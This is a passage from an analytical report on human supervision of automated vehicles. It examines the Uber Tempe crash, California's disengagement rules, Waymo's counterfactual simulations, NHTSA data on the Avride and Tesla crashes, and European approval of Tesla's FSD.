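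The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator closest to it can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control over the outcome. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

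Uber chose the braking limits, switched off Volvo's emergency brake, removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the cabin video. Vasquez made none of these decisions, but she was the only person prosecutors charged. Uber could also have expected some safety drivers to stop paying attention, since psychologists had studied complacency for decades and the company had already caught 18 drivers on their phones.

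Elish's argument is difficult to apply here because Vasquez did have control of the car. She could have switched the system off at any point by pressing the brake. She had completed three weeks of training that covered pedestrians crossing mid-block, and Uber had told its drivers not to use phones. The law journal commentary asks whether we can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. A driver watching the road would have had about 2.7 seconds to respond, so an instant response wasn't necessary.

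A defender of Elish could reply that people can't fully control their attention, and that supervising a car that nearly always drives well wears it down. That would be a good defence of a driver who had watched the road, become drowsy and failed to see Herzberg, but it is much weaker for one who streamed a television show for the whole trip, if that is what she was watching.

Even if Vasquez is responsible for not watching the road, that doesn't make Uber any less responsible for making one person's attention so important. Either an attentive driver or Volvo's emergency brake would probably have prevented the death on its own, so we can't determine who deserves more of the blame by asking what would have prevented the crash.

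The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. But the agency doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

Elish's argument is more persuasive as a warning about prevention. Prosecuting a safety driver may persuade others to put their phones away, but it does not fix a software fault or a disabled emergency brake. Uber was responsible for fixing both, and did so after the crash without being criminally charged.

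### What a single crash can tell us about frequency

The investigation provides strong evidence of how the crash happened. The software log, video and phone records came from separate systems, so investigators could check them against one another. Simulations and track tests showed what would probably have happened if Volvo's emergency braking system had been on. Few experiments on safety drivers provide this much detail about a real failure.

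It can't tell us how often such crashes happen. One death gives a very uncertain rate, even if we know how far the fleet has driven. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet with one death in *N* miles has a 95% confidence interval of about

0.025/*N* to 5.6/*N* deaths per mile

The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one. Dividing one death by the 560,000 miles on this route would be even more misleading, because we would be choosing the route after learning that someone had died there.

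The investigation also can't provide a miss rate for safety drivers, because that would require the number of dangerous failures that Uber's drivers caught, as well as the one that Vasquez missed. The 18 phone violations don't show how common phone use was, because Uber mostly looked at video after someone had reported a problem. A random sample would have been much more useful. If Uber had checked one randomly chosen moment from each of 300 shifts and found nobody using a phone, it could have been 95% confident that its drivers were on their phones less than 1% of the time.

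Uber's earlier safety record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Between September 2016 and that crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Two involved vandalism, one was a collision with a bent post, and in the remaining one a safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A manager reading that list could have concluded that other drivers were the main danger, even though the software still had no proper way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

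## Crash and intervention records of fleets with trained safety drivers

Estimating how often safety drivers prevent crashes requires records from whole fleets, and public records in the United States provide only some of the information needed. California has collected reports of takeovers for more than a decade, NHTSA collects crash reports, and Waymo has published simulations of what would have happened if its drivers had not stepped in.

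### California's disengagement reports

California has required companies with testing permits to report every year how far their cars drove and when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The companies also describe where and under what conditions each disengagement happened. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In the previous 12 months they covered 4,498,066 miles, 3,945,171 of them with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The year before that, they covered over 9 million miles.

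These totals are a poor guide to how much self-driving goes on in the state. Companies don't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, so when a fleet moves from testing to commercial service, it drops out of the reports. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads, other states and systems below Level 3.

Outsiders often treat miles per disengagement (a company's miles divided by its disengagements) as a safety score. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used it to argue that Uber's partner Nuro was getting worse, since Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

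Worse software is only one possible explanation for Nuro's threefold drop in miles per disengagement. Driving more in difficult areas could also cause it. Suppose the same software needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. A fleet that does 20% of its driving downtown will average about 4,200 miles per disengagement. If it raises that share to 80%, the average falls to about 1,200, a slightly bigger drop than Nuro's. Telling safety drivers to take over sooner could also lower the average.

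Comparing two companies is even harder, because one company's crews may take over more readily than the other's. In this invented example, both companies drive on the same roads.

| Per 10,000 miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1 | 4 |
| Failures the driver catches | 1 | 3 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 9 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Company B has the better intervention score, although its software fails four times as often as Company A's and its drivers miss one failure in four. Company A could overtake Company B by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, but it would be bad for a regulator to reward that habit. The California DMV warns that it did not design the intervention reports for comparing companies.

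### What California's 2026 rules count instead

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, and dropped disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and described them as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine ones. That is broader than the definition the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium quoted in 2019, so companies may well have disagreed about what to count.

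Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The department defines this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Industry commenters had asked for this measure, partly to avoid reporting routine events.

The change removes much of the noise that precautionary takeovers added to the reports, but it may also exclude some of the most important failures. If a sensor stops working and the driver takes over, the company clearly has to report it. If every component works but the software starts to merge into a van, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Whether the new reports are more useful than the old ones will depend largely on how the department treats such cases.

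The California DMV announced that the new rules also require data on hard braking. The department's February proposal would count braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it slows the car by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These data complement the system-failure reports well because nobody has to judge why the car braked. But they leave out slower city streets and may miss cases where a driver prevents a crash by steering instead of braking.

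Companies must also report miles travelled, more details of collisions, and driverless cars that get stuck. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Several of these measures are new, so it will take years to collect enough data to show a trend, and companies' new takeover figures won't be comparable with their old ones.

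### Replaying a takeover without the driver

A takeover count would be much more informative if we knew which takeovers prevented a crash. Developers estimate this with counterfactual simulation. In the simulation, the software keeps driving without the driver's braking or steering, and simulated road users respond to it. If the simulated car hits something, the developer counts the takeover as having prevented a collision. Engineers use the same kind of replay to look for software faults after a takeover.

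*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early public example, covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo included takeovers of every kind, a broader set than California required companies to report. It counted 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones, many of them minor.

| | Contacts | Miles per contact |
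|---|---|---|
| Actual | 18 | 339,000 |
| Simulated, had the driver not taken over | 29 | 210,000 |
| Both | 47 | 130,000 |

If the simulations were right, Waymo's operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%, and the cars would have had 2.6 times as many contacts without them. The operators weren't necessarily at fault for the other 18. When someone drives into the back of a test car at a red light, for example, the software hasn't failed and the operator has little chance to prevent the crash.

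The simulated contacts depend on how well the simulator predicts other people's behaviour. Suppose a test car drifts towards a van 1 metre away at half a metre per second, and the safety driver steers back before they touch. In the replay, the car keeps drifting and reaches the van after 2 seconds unless the van moves away. If the van needs half a second to move away, its driver has to react within 1.5 seconds.

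Nobody knows how quickly that driver would have reacted, so the engineers have to assume a range of reaction times. If the times follow a log-normal curve with median *t* and a spread of 0.4, the chance of a collision is

*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(1.5/*t*) / 0.4)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Assumed median reaction time | Collisions in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 16 |
| 1.25 seconds | 32 |
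| 1.5 seconds | 50 |

A half-second difference in the assumed reaction time triples the number of simulated collisions. The simulator can't reuse the van driver's recorded actions, because that driver was next to a test car that had already steered back. If it did, the van would continue as if the test car weren't drifting, and the replay would count some collisions that a real driver would have avoided. A model that assumes perfectly attentive drivers would miss some collisions that real drivers would have had.

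If better simulation assumptions doubled Waymo's 29 simulated contacts, the combined rate would rise to one contact per 80,000 miles. If they halved the number, the rate would fall to about one per 190,000. The true error could be larger or smaller, but a twofold error in the simulated count changes the combined rate by less than a factor of two, because the 18 actual contacts stay the same.

Developers can test the simulated road users by simulating scenes in which nobody took over and comparing their movements with the recorded ones. This works well for everyday driving but much less well for emergencies, which matter most here and are rare in the recordings. A stronger test is to predict the crash rate without a safety driver, then remove the driver and compare the prediction with the actual rate. Waymo's later driverless record measures that rate, although its software and service areas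 have changed since 2020. A company whose cars still need a safety driver can't run this test yet.

### Crashes with a safety driver on board

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. The analysis includes any crash in which the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver took over just before it.

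Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, about 400 happened with a safety driver on board. In 272 of those, the system was still in control at impact. These 272 crashes are weak evidence that safety drivers missed system failures, because the car was standing still in 58% of them and other vehicles caused most of the contact. The table shows two common types of crash, rear-end collisions and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way.

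| | No safety driver | Safety driver, system still driving | Safety driver had taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the automated car from behind | 256 | 156 | 15 |
| Automated car hit the vehicle ahead | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the automated car | 234 | 29 | 16 |
| Automated car sideswiped another vehicle | 8 | 1 | 8 |

In 186 of these crashes, the system was still driving with a safety driver on board, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only one. In another 45, the driver had deliberately taken over, and the test car was the striking vehicle in 14 (31%).

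Drivers take over when they think their car is about to hit something, and some do so too late to avoid a crash. A few may also have braked or steered badly after taking over. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out every takeover that prevented a crash, so they don't show that taking over is dangerous.

Only one sideswipe happened with the system still driving. Drivers had almost always taken over by the time a test car hit another moving vehicle, even though this didn't prevent the crash. They were worse at taking over before hitting objects and parked cars. Test cars with the system still engaged had 21 single-vehicle frontal collisions: 14 with stationary objects such as debris, 4 with pedestrians or animals, and 3 with parked vehicles.

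Cars with no safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in NHTSA's data in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, mostly because driverless fleets grew. The data don't include mileage. Espeland (2026), who presented the same crashes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, warned that the figures don't support safety claims.

### Avride in Dallas and Austin

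A small Texas fleet run by Avride, a subsidiary of the technology company Nebius, soon had further crashes of this previously rare kind. Avride fits its automated driving system to Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars, which have carried Uber passengers in Dallas since 3 December 2025 with an operator in the driver's seat.

On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, numbered PE26003, covering an estimated 200 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The system was driving in all of them, and an operator was supervising it from the driver's seat. Investigators watched video of each crash and described four kinds of mistake:

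- changing lanes into the path of a vehicle alongside, or directly into it
- failing to slow down for a slow or stopped vehicle ahead
- failing to slow down for or avoid a vehicle entering the lane
- hitting a stationary object that partly blocked the lane

NHTSA wrote that this might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13616*, a copy of Avride's crash report, describes a December 2025 crash in which an Avride car travelling at 20 mph came up behind a pickup parked in its lane and began to move left, where a van was driving. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13624* describes another crash that month, in which a car changing lanes at 7 mph made contact with a heavy truck.

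The only injury in the investigation is doubtful, though it can't be ruled out. An Avride car clipped the open door of a parked pickup at 14 mph, and nobody reported being hurt at the scene. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13612* (2026) shows that the other party's insurer told Avride of an injury in January 2026 but never documented it, so Avride changed its report back to "no injury" in May.

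In The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*, Avride said that most of the incidents happened at low speed and that other road users triggered many of them. It also said that it had made changes after each incident and that incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage. These claims may be true, but Avride gave no mileage figures to support the last one, and other people's mistakes don't explain why a car would merge into a vehicle beside it.

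According to Jones in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, only one report on the Avride crashes mentioned an operator trying to intervene. The reports are short, so other operators may have tried too. But the system was still driving during every crash, which suggests that few operators took over in time. The Autopian reported that Avride wouldn't discuss whether the operators could have prevented the crashes.

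### The recall of August 2026

Avride recalled 223 driving systems in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company said its software could make the car veer, merge or change lanes, with or without signalling, without leaving a safe gap to a vehicle alongside. This could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride attributed the fault to software that could carry out a wrong manoeuvre "with high confidence".

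A rough calculation shows how little time that might be. Suppose two cars are driving side by side, 1.6 metres apart, and the test car begins to accelerate sideways at *a* = 1 metre per second squared. The operator can counter-steer at *b* = 3. The last moment to start doing so, measured from the beginning of the swerve across a gap *g*, is

*T* = √(2*g* / (*a*(1 + *a*/*b*))) ≈ 1.5 seconds

After half a second, the car has moved only 12 centimetres, which looks like a normal correction. After one second, it has moved half a metre and the mistake is obvious, but the operator has only about half a second left.

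Avride's remedy came in two parts that are easy to confuse.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January to 26 March | Avride releases three updates that restrict sideways moves |
| 27 April | The last of these updates has reached every affected car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 14 July | Avride releases an update with a collision warning for operators |
| 8 August | The warning is in 60% of the fleet |
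| 19 August | Avride files the recall |
| 31 August | Avride's target for installing the warning in every car |

The updates from January to March repair the fault by limiting where the car may move sideways and stopping it from changing lanes when the software detects a potential conflict. The July update instead helps the operator if the fault comes back.

NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), limits the fault to software older than the 5 January release but gives 31 August as the date by which all cars would have the remedy. Avride's more detailed account gives 27 April as the end of the repair and includes every car without the July software in the recall. Without that account, a reader could conclude from the August date that Avride left the fault in place all summer.

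A warning at the start of the swerve could help considerably, because it would give the operator in our example about 1.5 seconds instead of half a second. But if the driving system recognises the van beside it, it should cancel the lane change itself, as the earlier updates are meant to ensure. The warning would therefore add little unless, like a backup brake, it has its own sensors or software, and the filing doesn't say whether it does.

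Lack of time also can't explain all 16 crashes, because the recall concerns only sideways moves. A car at 14 mph needs less than 3 metres to stop if it brakes hard. If the operator could see the pickup's open door from 40 metres away, the operator had nearly 6 seconds to start braking. The operator may have expected the car to leave enough room and realised only a few metres from the door that it wouldn't. That would be the same mistake Volvo's test-track drivers made, but at a speed that usually gives a person more time to correct it.

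### Sixteen crashes, 21 incidents

Avride wrote in its recall filing that NHTSA had opened the investigation over 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA's opening document lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the report on the open-door crash, so it covers 16 incidents. Most likely, NHTSA had added five incidents by 26 June, when it asked Avride for information about 21, and Avride then gave the later number as the count at the opening.

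Two April crashes in Dallas could be among the additions. In one, the Avride car was passing an SUV with an open door (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14923*). In the other, it had just changed lanes to get around a parked work truck (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14925*).

NHTSA chose cases that raised doubts about the software, so neither number includes all of Avride's crashes. It left out a January crash in which another driver ran a stop sign and hit an Avride car, even though someone went to hospital with a minor injury (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13952*). It also left out one in which a car reversed into a stopped Avride vehicle while the safety driver sounded the horn (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13626*). The 16 cases are therefore good evidence of what the software got wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

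The investigation was probably still open in early December 2026. The Machine Record, a private register of incidents, lists nothing after the recall in its entry *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. None of the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list of 2 December concerns Avride, so the agency had not recently moved the case to an engineering analysis, the next stage.

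### The figures that are missing

To judge Avride's operators, we would need to know how many dangerous failures they caught. If they missed 16 and caught 48, they missed 25%. If they caught 1,584, they missed only 1%, a much better record than that of Volvo's test-track drivers.

Avride has at least some of this information, because it used disengagement data and near-miss records in the review that led to the recall. It sent NHTSA its response and supporting information on 7 August. Replaying the takeovers in a simulator would give a rough count of the failures that operators caught. The result would still be uncertain, because there were only 16 misses, and chance alone gives that count a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 26.

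The mileage matters just as much. If 200 cars each drove 50 miles a day for 120 days, they covered 1.2 million miles, and 16 crashes would be about 13 per million miles. At 200 miles a day, the rate would be about 3 per million. Readers could easily check Avride's claim that incidents became rarer relative to mileage if the company published its monthly mileage. California's reports can't supply those totals because they leave out testing in other states.

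Even with the mileage, Avride's crash record would be difficult to compare with that of ordinary drivers. Avride has to report a scrape at 7 mph, while most people would probably never report one to the police. The injury-crash rates used to judge Waymo's driverless cars don't help much either, because Avride's 16 crashes include at most one injury, which is disputed.

A fairer comparison would be with Avride's own operators driving the same cars by hand on the same streets. The operators would be equally sober and well trained in both cases, and the cars' sensors could record every scrape. Avride could probably make this comparison within a few months, since minor contacts are frequent enough to measure. If the crash rate were higher with the system on, the company would be exposing other road users to extra danger to test its software.

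## Tesla's records with owners, onboard monitors and remote operators as the fallback

Avride's operators were trained employees sitting behind a steering wheel. Tesla has relied on customers, who sit behind the wheel without special training, and on trained employees, who may not have a steering wheel.

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most kinds of road while the owner supervises. Robotaxi, Tesla's taxi service, runs on a modified version of FSD. Its fallback has been an employee in the car, a remote operator, or the software itself. NHTSA keeps crash reports for driver assistance and for automated driving systems in separate files, so FSD and Robotaxi have separate records.

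### How Tesla checks that owners are watching

Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, checked for attention by sensing small forces from the driver's hands on the wheel. The NTSB criticised this method after several fatal crashes. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla hit a truck crossing the highway. The Tesla's driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of them. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB concluded after that crash that touching the wheel is a poor measure of attention.

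In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to strengthen Autopilot's checks, as the Turkish report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı* recounts. NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024. It had counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Crashes continued after the recall, so NHTSA began investigating whether the new checks were good enough.

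FSD now relies mainly on a camera that watches the driver's face. Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators, describes warnings that escalate to "Take Over Immediately", after which the car slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Prompts to hold the wheel have become less important. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't get them, and that NHTSA was looking into the possible change. Drivers with that much experience may well trust the car most.

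Dropping the hands-on reminders may do little harm, since they didn't make Volvo's test-track drivers steer any earlier. It matters more whether the camera can tell when a driver has stopped paying attention. Tesla's evidence is that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes under FSD followed an attention warning within 7 seconds, though that is still about 13 million. The figure also comes from the monitoring system itself, so it counts drivers as attentive when the camera misses their inattention.

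Tesla says that over 90% of drivers in its European test cars made a safety check before crossing a lane line. These drivers were Tesla's own test staff, and looking at the car's screen counted as a check. A driver who looks only at the screen won't see a cyclist that the software has missed.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the US transport secretary to act on drivers who sleep at the wheel. He cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos are good evidence that the checks on drivers can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely film drivers who stay awake.

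Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese account of the letter, reports that some owners had bypassed the camera by simple means. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that tells drowsy drivers to stay focused with FSD, because it could encourage them to switch the system on. The message should tell them to stop and rest instead. A drowsy person is probably safer in a car that keeps its lane than in one that doesn't, but supervising the system seems to bring out sleepiness that steering by hand hides.

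*The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes an update that lets FSD keep trying to recover from some errors instead of immediately shutting down and handing control to the driver. FSD did this twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York that needed no human takeover. The update spares owners some sudden handovers, but it also gives them fewer reminders that the system can fail.

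### Federal investigations and a jury's verdict

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Chinese agency report, the investigation was based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

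An owner should often be able to catch that mistake. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 45 mph and would normally brake at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who notices that it hasn't started to brake has 3.6 seconds before hard braking must begin, by the waiting formula from earlier. The driver has much less time if the car stops properly and then sets off while the light is still red.

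In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD fails to recognise when fog, glare or other poor visibility prevents its cameras from seeing well enough, or fails to warn the driver. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, after identifying nine incidents, one of them fatal. This step usually comes before a decision on whether to seek a recall.

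Courts have had to divide responsibility between owner and manufacturer. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by a parked SUV. The driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's braking. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. No jury ever decided Uber's share of the blame for the Tempe crash.

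### What 5.3 million miles per collision can mean

Tesla claims that FSD is several times safer than an average driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives February 2026 figures of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. The news site Electrek quotes Tesla's figure for the average US driver as one per 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times better.

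**Road type** explains part of the gap. In Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of Tesla's November 2025 figures, the US averages are one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 elsewhere. Suppose that FSD made no difference at all, and that ordinary drivers did 35% of their miles on highways. They would average one collision per

1 / (0.35/1.5 + 0.65/0.505) ≈ 0.66 million miles

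which matches Tesla's overall figure. About 65% of FSD's miles in 2025 were on highways. With that mix, the same drivers would have gone 0.89 million miles between collisions, so FSD's advantage on a like-for-like mix falls from eight times to about six.

Tesla also publishes separate highway figures, but they don't provide an independent check. Federal data aren't split the same way, so Tesla divides the national average using the ratio in its own manually driven fleet. Koopman argues that the definition of a highway is also unclear. His supporting comparison is weaker because it compares Tesla's collision rates with federal death rates, and crashes on fast rural roads are more likely to be fatal.

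**Crash definition** matters at least as much. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or a similar one-time device deploys. Its US average counts vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and many of those vehicles may have had no airbag deployment. If half had none, Tesla's advantage would fall from six times to three. The US average also misses crashes that nobody reported to the police, which biases the comparison against Tesla.

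The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. A better comparison is with Teslas that people drive by hand with automatic emergency braking and similar features switched on.

| Comparison, major collisions | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|
| US average, all roads | 8 times |
| US average, same mix of roads | About 6 times |
| The same, if half the US vehicles had no airbag deployment | About 3 times |
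| Manually driven Teslas with active safety, by type of road | 1.7 to 3.2 times |

The last row comes from Tesla's European safety case, and the advantage is smallest on local streets. Tesla concedes in the safety case that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that the results aren't causal estimates. Yet in the same document it calls FSD "demonstrably safer than manual driving". Owners decide when to use the system, and if they switch it off in a downpour, those dangerous miles count as manual driving.

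Koopman also objects that Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the last 5 seconds, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably excludes fewer crashes than it seems to, because in Wang and Zhou's road data, drivers who braked were closest to a collision about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. His concern about missing data may be more serious, because he knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says the car was too badly damaged to send a report.

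These figures are limited evidence about the software because drivers step in to prevent some crashes. Even if every major collision came from a software failure that the owner missed, the same 5.3 million miles could reflect software that rarely fails, or software that fails often with owners who usually intervene in time.

| Failures that owners catch | Miles between dangerous software failures |
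|---|---|
| 90% | 530,000 |
| 99% | 53,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,300 |

Other drivers caused some of the collisions, so the true distances are longer. Even so, a system that needs rescuing every 53,000 miles would be far from ready to drive unsupervised. FSD may well reduce crashes when an attentive owner uses it, but Tesla's data can't establish by how much or show that the owner is no longer needed.

### UN Regulation 171 and approval in Europe

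Countries that apply UN vehicle rules, including EU members, require more than a manufacturer's own assurance. UN Regulation No. 171 sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems, as Regulation No. 157 does for Level 3. Regulation 171 requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged, and it restricts what the system may do without the driver prompting it. Tesla's list of requested exemptions shows where FSD conflicts with Regulation 171.

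| Subject | What the regulation restricts | What Tesla wants |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Driving without prompts to hold the wheel | No prompts while the camera can monitor the driver |
| Manoeuvres | Lane changes and turns that the system starts | Freedom to start them on all roads, with the same condition |
| Inattentive driver | Starting a manoeuvre during attention warnings | Freedom to start it anyway |
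| Bends | Sideways acceleration above a set limit | Higher limits |
| Speed | Driving faster than the detected speed limit | Matching the surrounding traffic in some cases |

The request about inattentive drivers is the hardest to justify. A car in a lane that is about to end may have to move over whatever the driver is doing, but it can easily postpone overtaking until the driver is looking at the road again.

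Tesla's European tests covered 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the formula for crash-free miles, this record would show with 95% confidence only that such collisions happen less than once per 264,000 miles, and only when Tesla's own test drivers supervise. In separate tests on fixed routes in six cities, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla classed none of the failures as critical to safety.

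Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows new technology that doesn't fit existing rules if it is at least as safe. A national authority can give provisional approval in its own country, and other countries may accept it. Finland approved Tesla's system in November 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Tesla already offered FSD in North America, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

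### Robotaxi moves the monitor, then removes them

Robotaxi began with an employee on board whose main power was to stop the car.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Service opens in Austin, with a monitor in the front passenger seat |
| September 2025 | Monitor sits at the wheel on trips that use highways |
| 22 January 2026 | First rides in Austin with no monitor in the car |
| April 2026 | Service opens in Dallas and Houston |
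| 3 September 2026 | Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, joins in Austin |
| November 2026 | Service runs round the clock, opens in San Antonio, and adds Cybercabs in Dallas |

The January change at first removed monitors from only "a few" cars, as Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) noted. Employees followed them in chase cars, Hurd reported, where they could see a mistake but couldn't grab the wheel.

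Driverless mileage stayed low until the summer. Tesla claimed 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the total was 3.11 million, 68% of it in Austin, according to the city-by-city figures in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person still sits at the wheel because Tesla lacks California's permits for driverless service.

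On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total might include supervised driving. It probably does, because the fleet would otherwise have had to cover about 150,000 driverless miles a day after mid-October, five times its average over the previous three months. Registrations are also a poor guide to the size of the service. Texas listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles on its register of automated vehicles in November, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* points out that a registered car may not be carrying riders.

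### The crash descriptions of May 2026

For most of a year, Tesla blacked out the written descriptions in its Robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released the descriptions for all 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. EVwire, which reproduced them, put the average speed at 5.9 mph.

Other road users caused many of the 17 crashes, for instance by driving into a stationary Robotaxi. When the software was at fault, it had mostly misjudged the space around the car. According to Electrek, Robotaxis drove into a metal chain across a parking-lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, and backed into a wooden pole. Monitors were aboard in most of the crashes, but a monitor in the passenger seat may not see a pole behind the car, and has to press the stop button early enough for the car to stop before it hits something.

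In May 2026 a Robotaxi in Dallas turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain, eight months after the Austin car had done the same at 6 mph. Waymo had recalled its cars over similar collisions a year before the Dallas crash.

### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

Two of the 17 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, and both began with a car that had stopped.

In July 2025 a Robotaxi in Austin failed to move forward, and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reported a minor injury. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

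In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's description, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* copies, the operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight ahead into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the left front wing and tyre.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor "behind the wheel" in both cases. That is doubtful for July 2025, when monitors in Austin rode in the passenger seat. From there, the monitor could have stopped the car but not steered it. At 8 mph, a car needs less than a metre to stop, so a monitor who saw the fence 10 metres ahead would have had about 2.5 seconds to act. The monitor had just asked the operator for expert help and may have assumed that the operator could see the fence too. Volvo's drivers made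 a similar assumption about their car.

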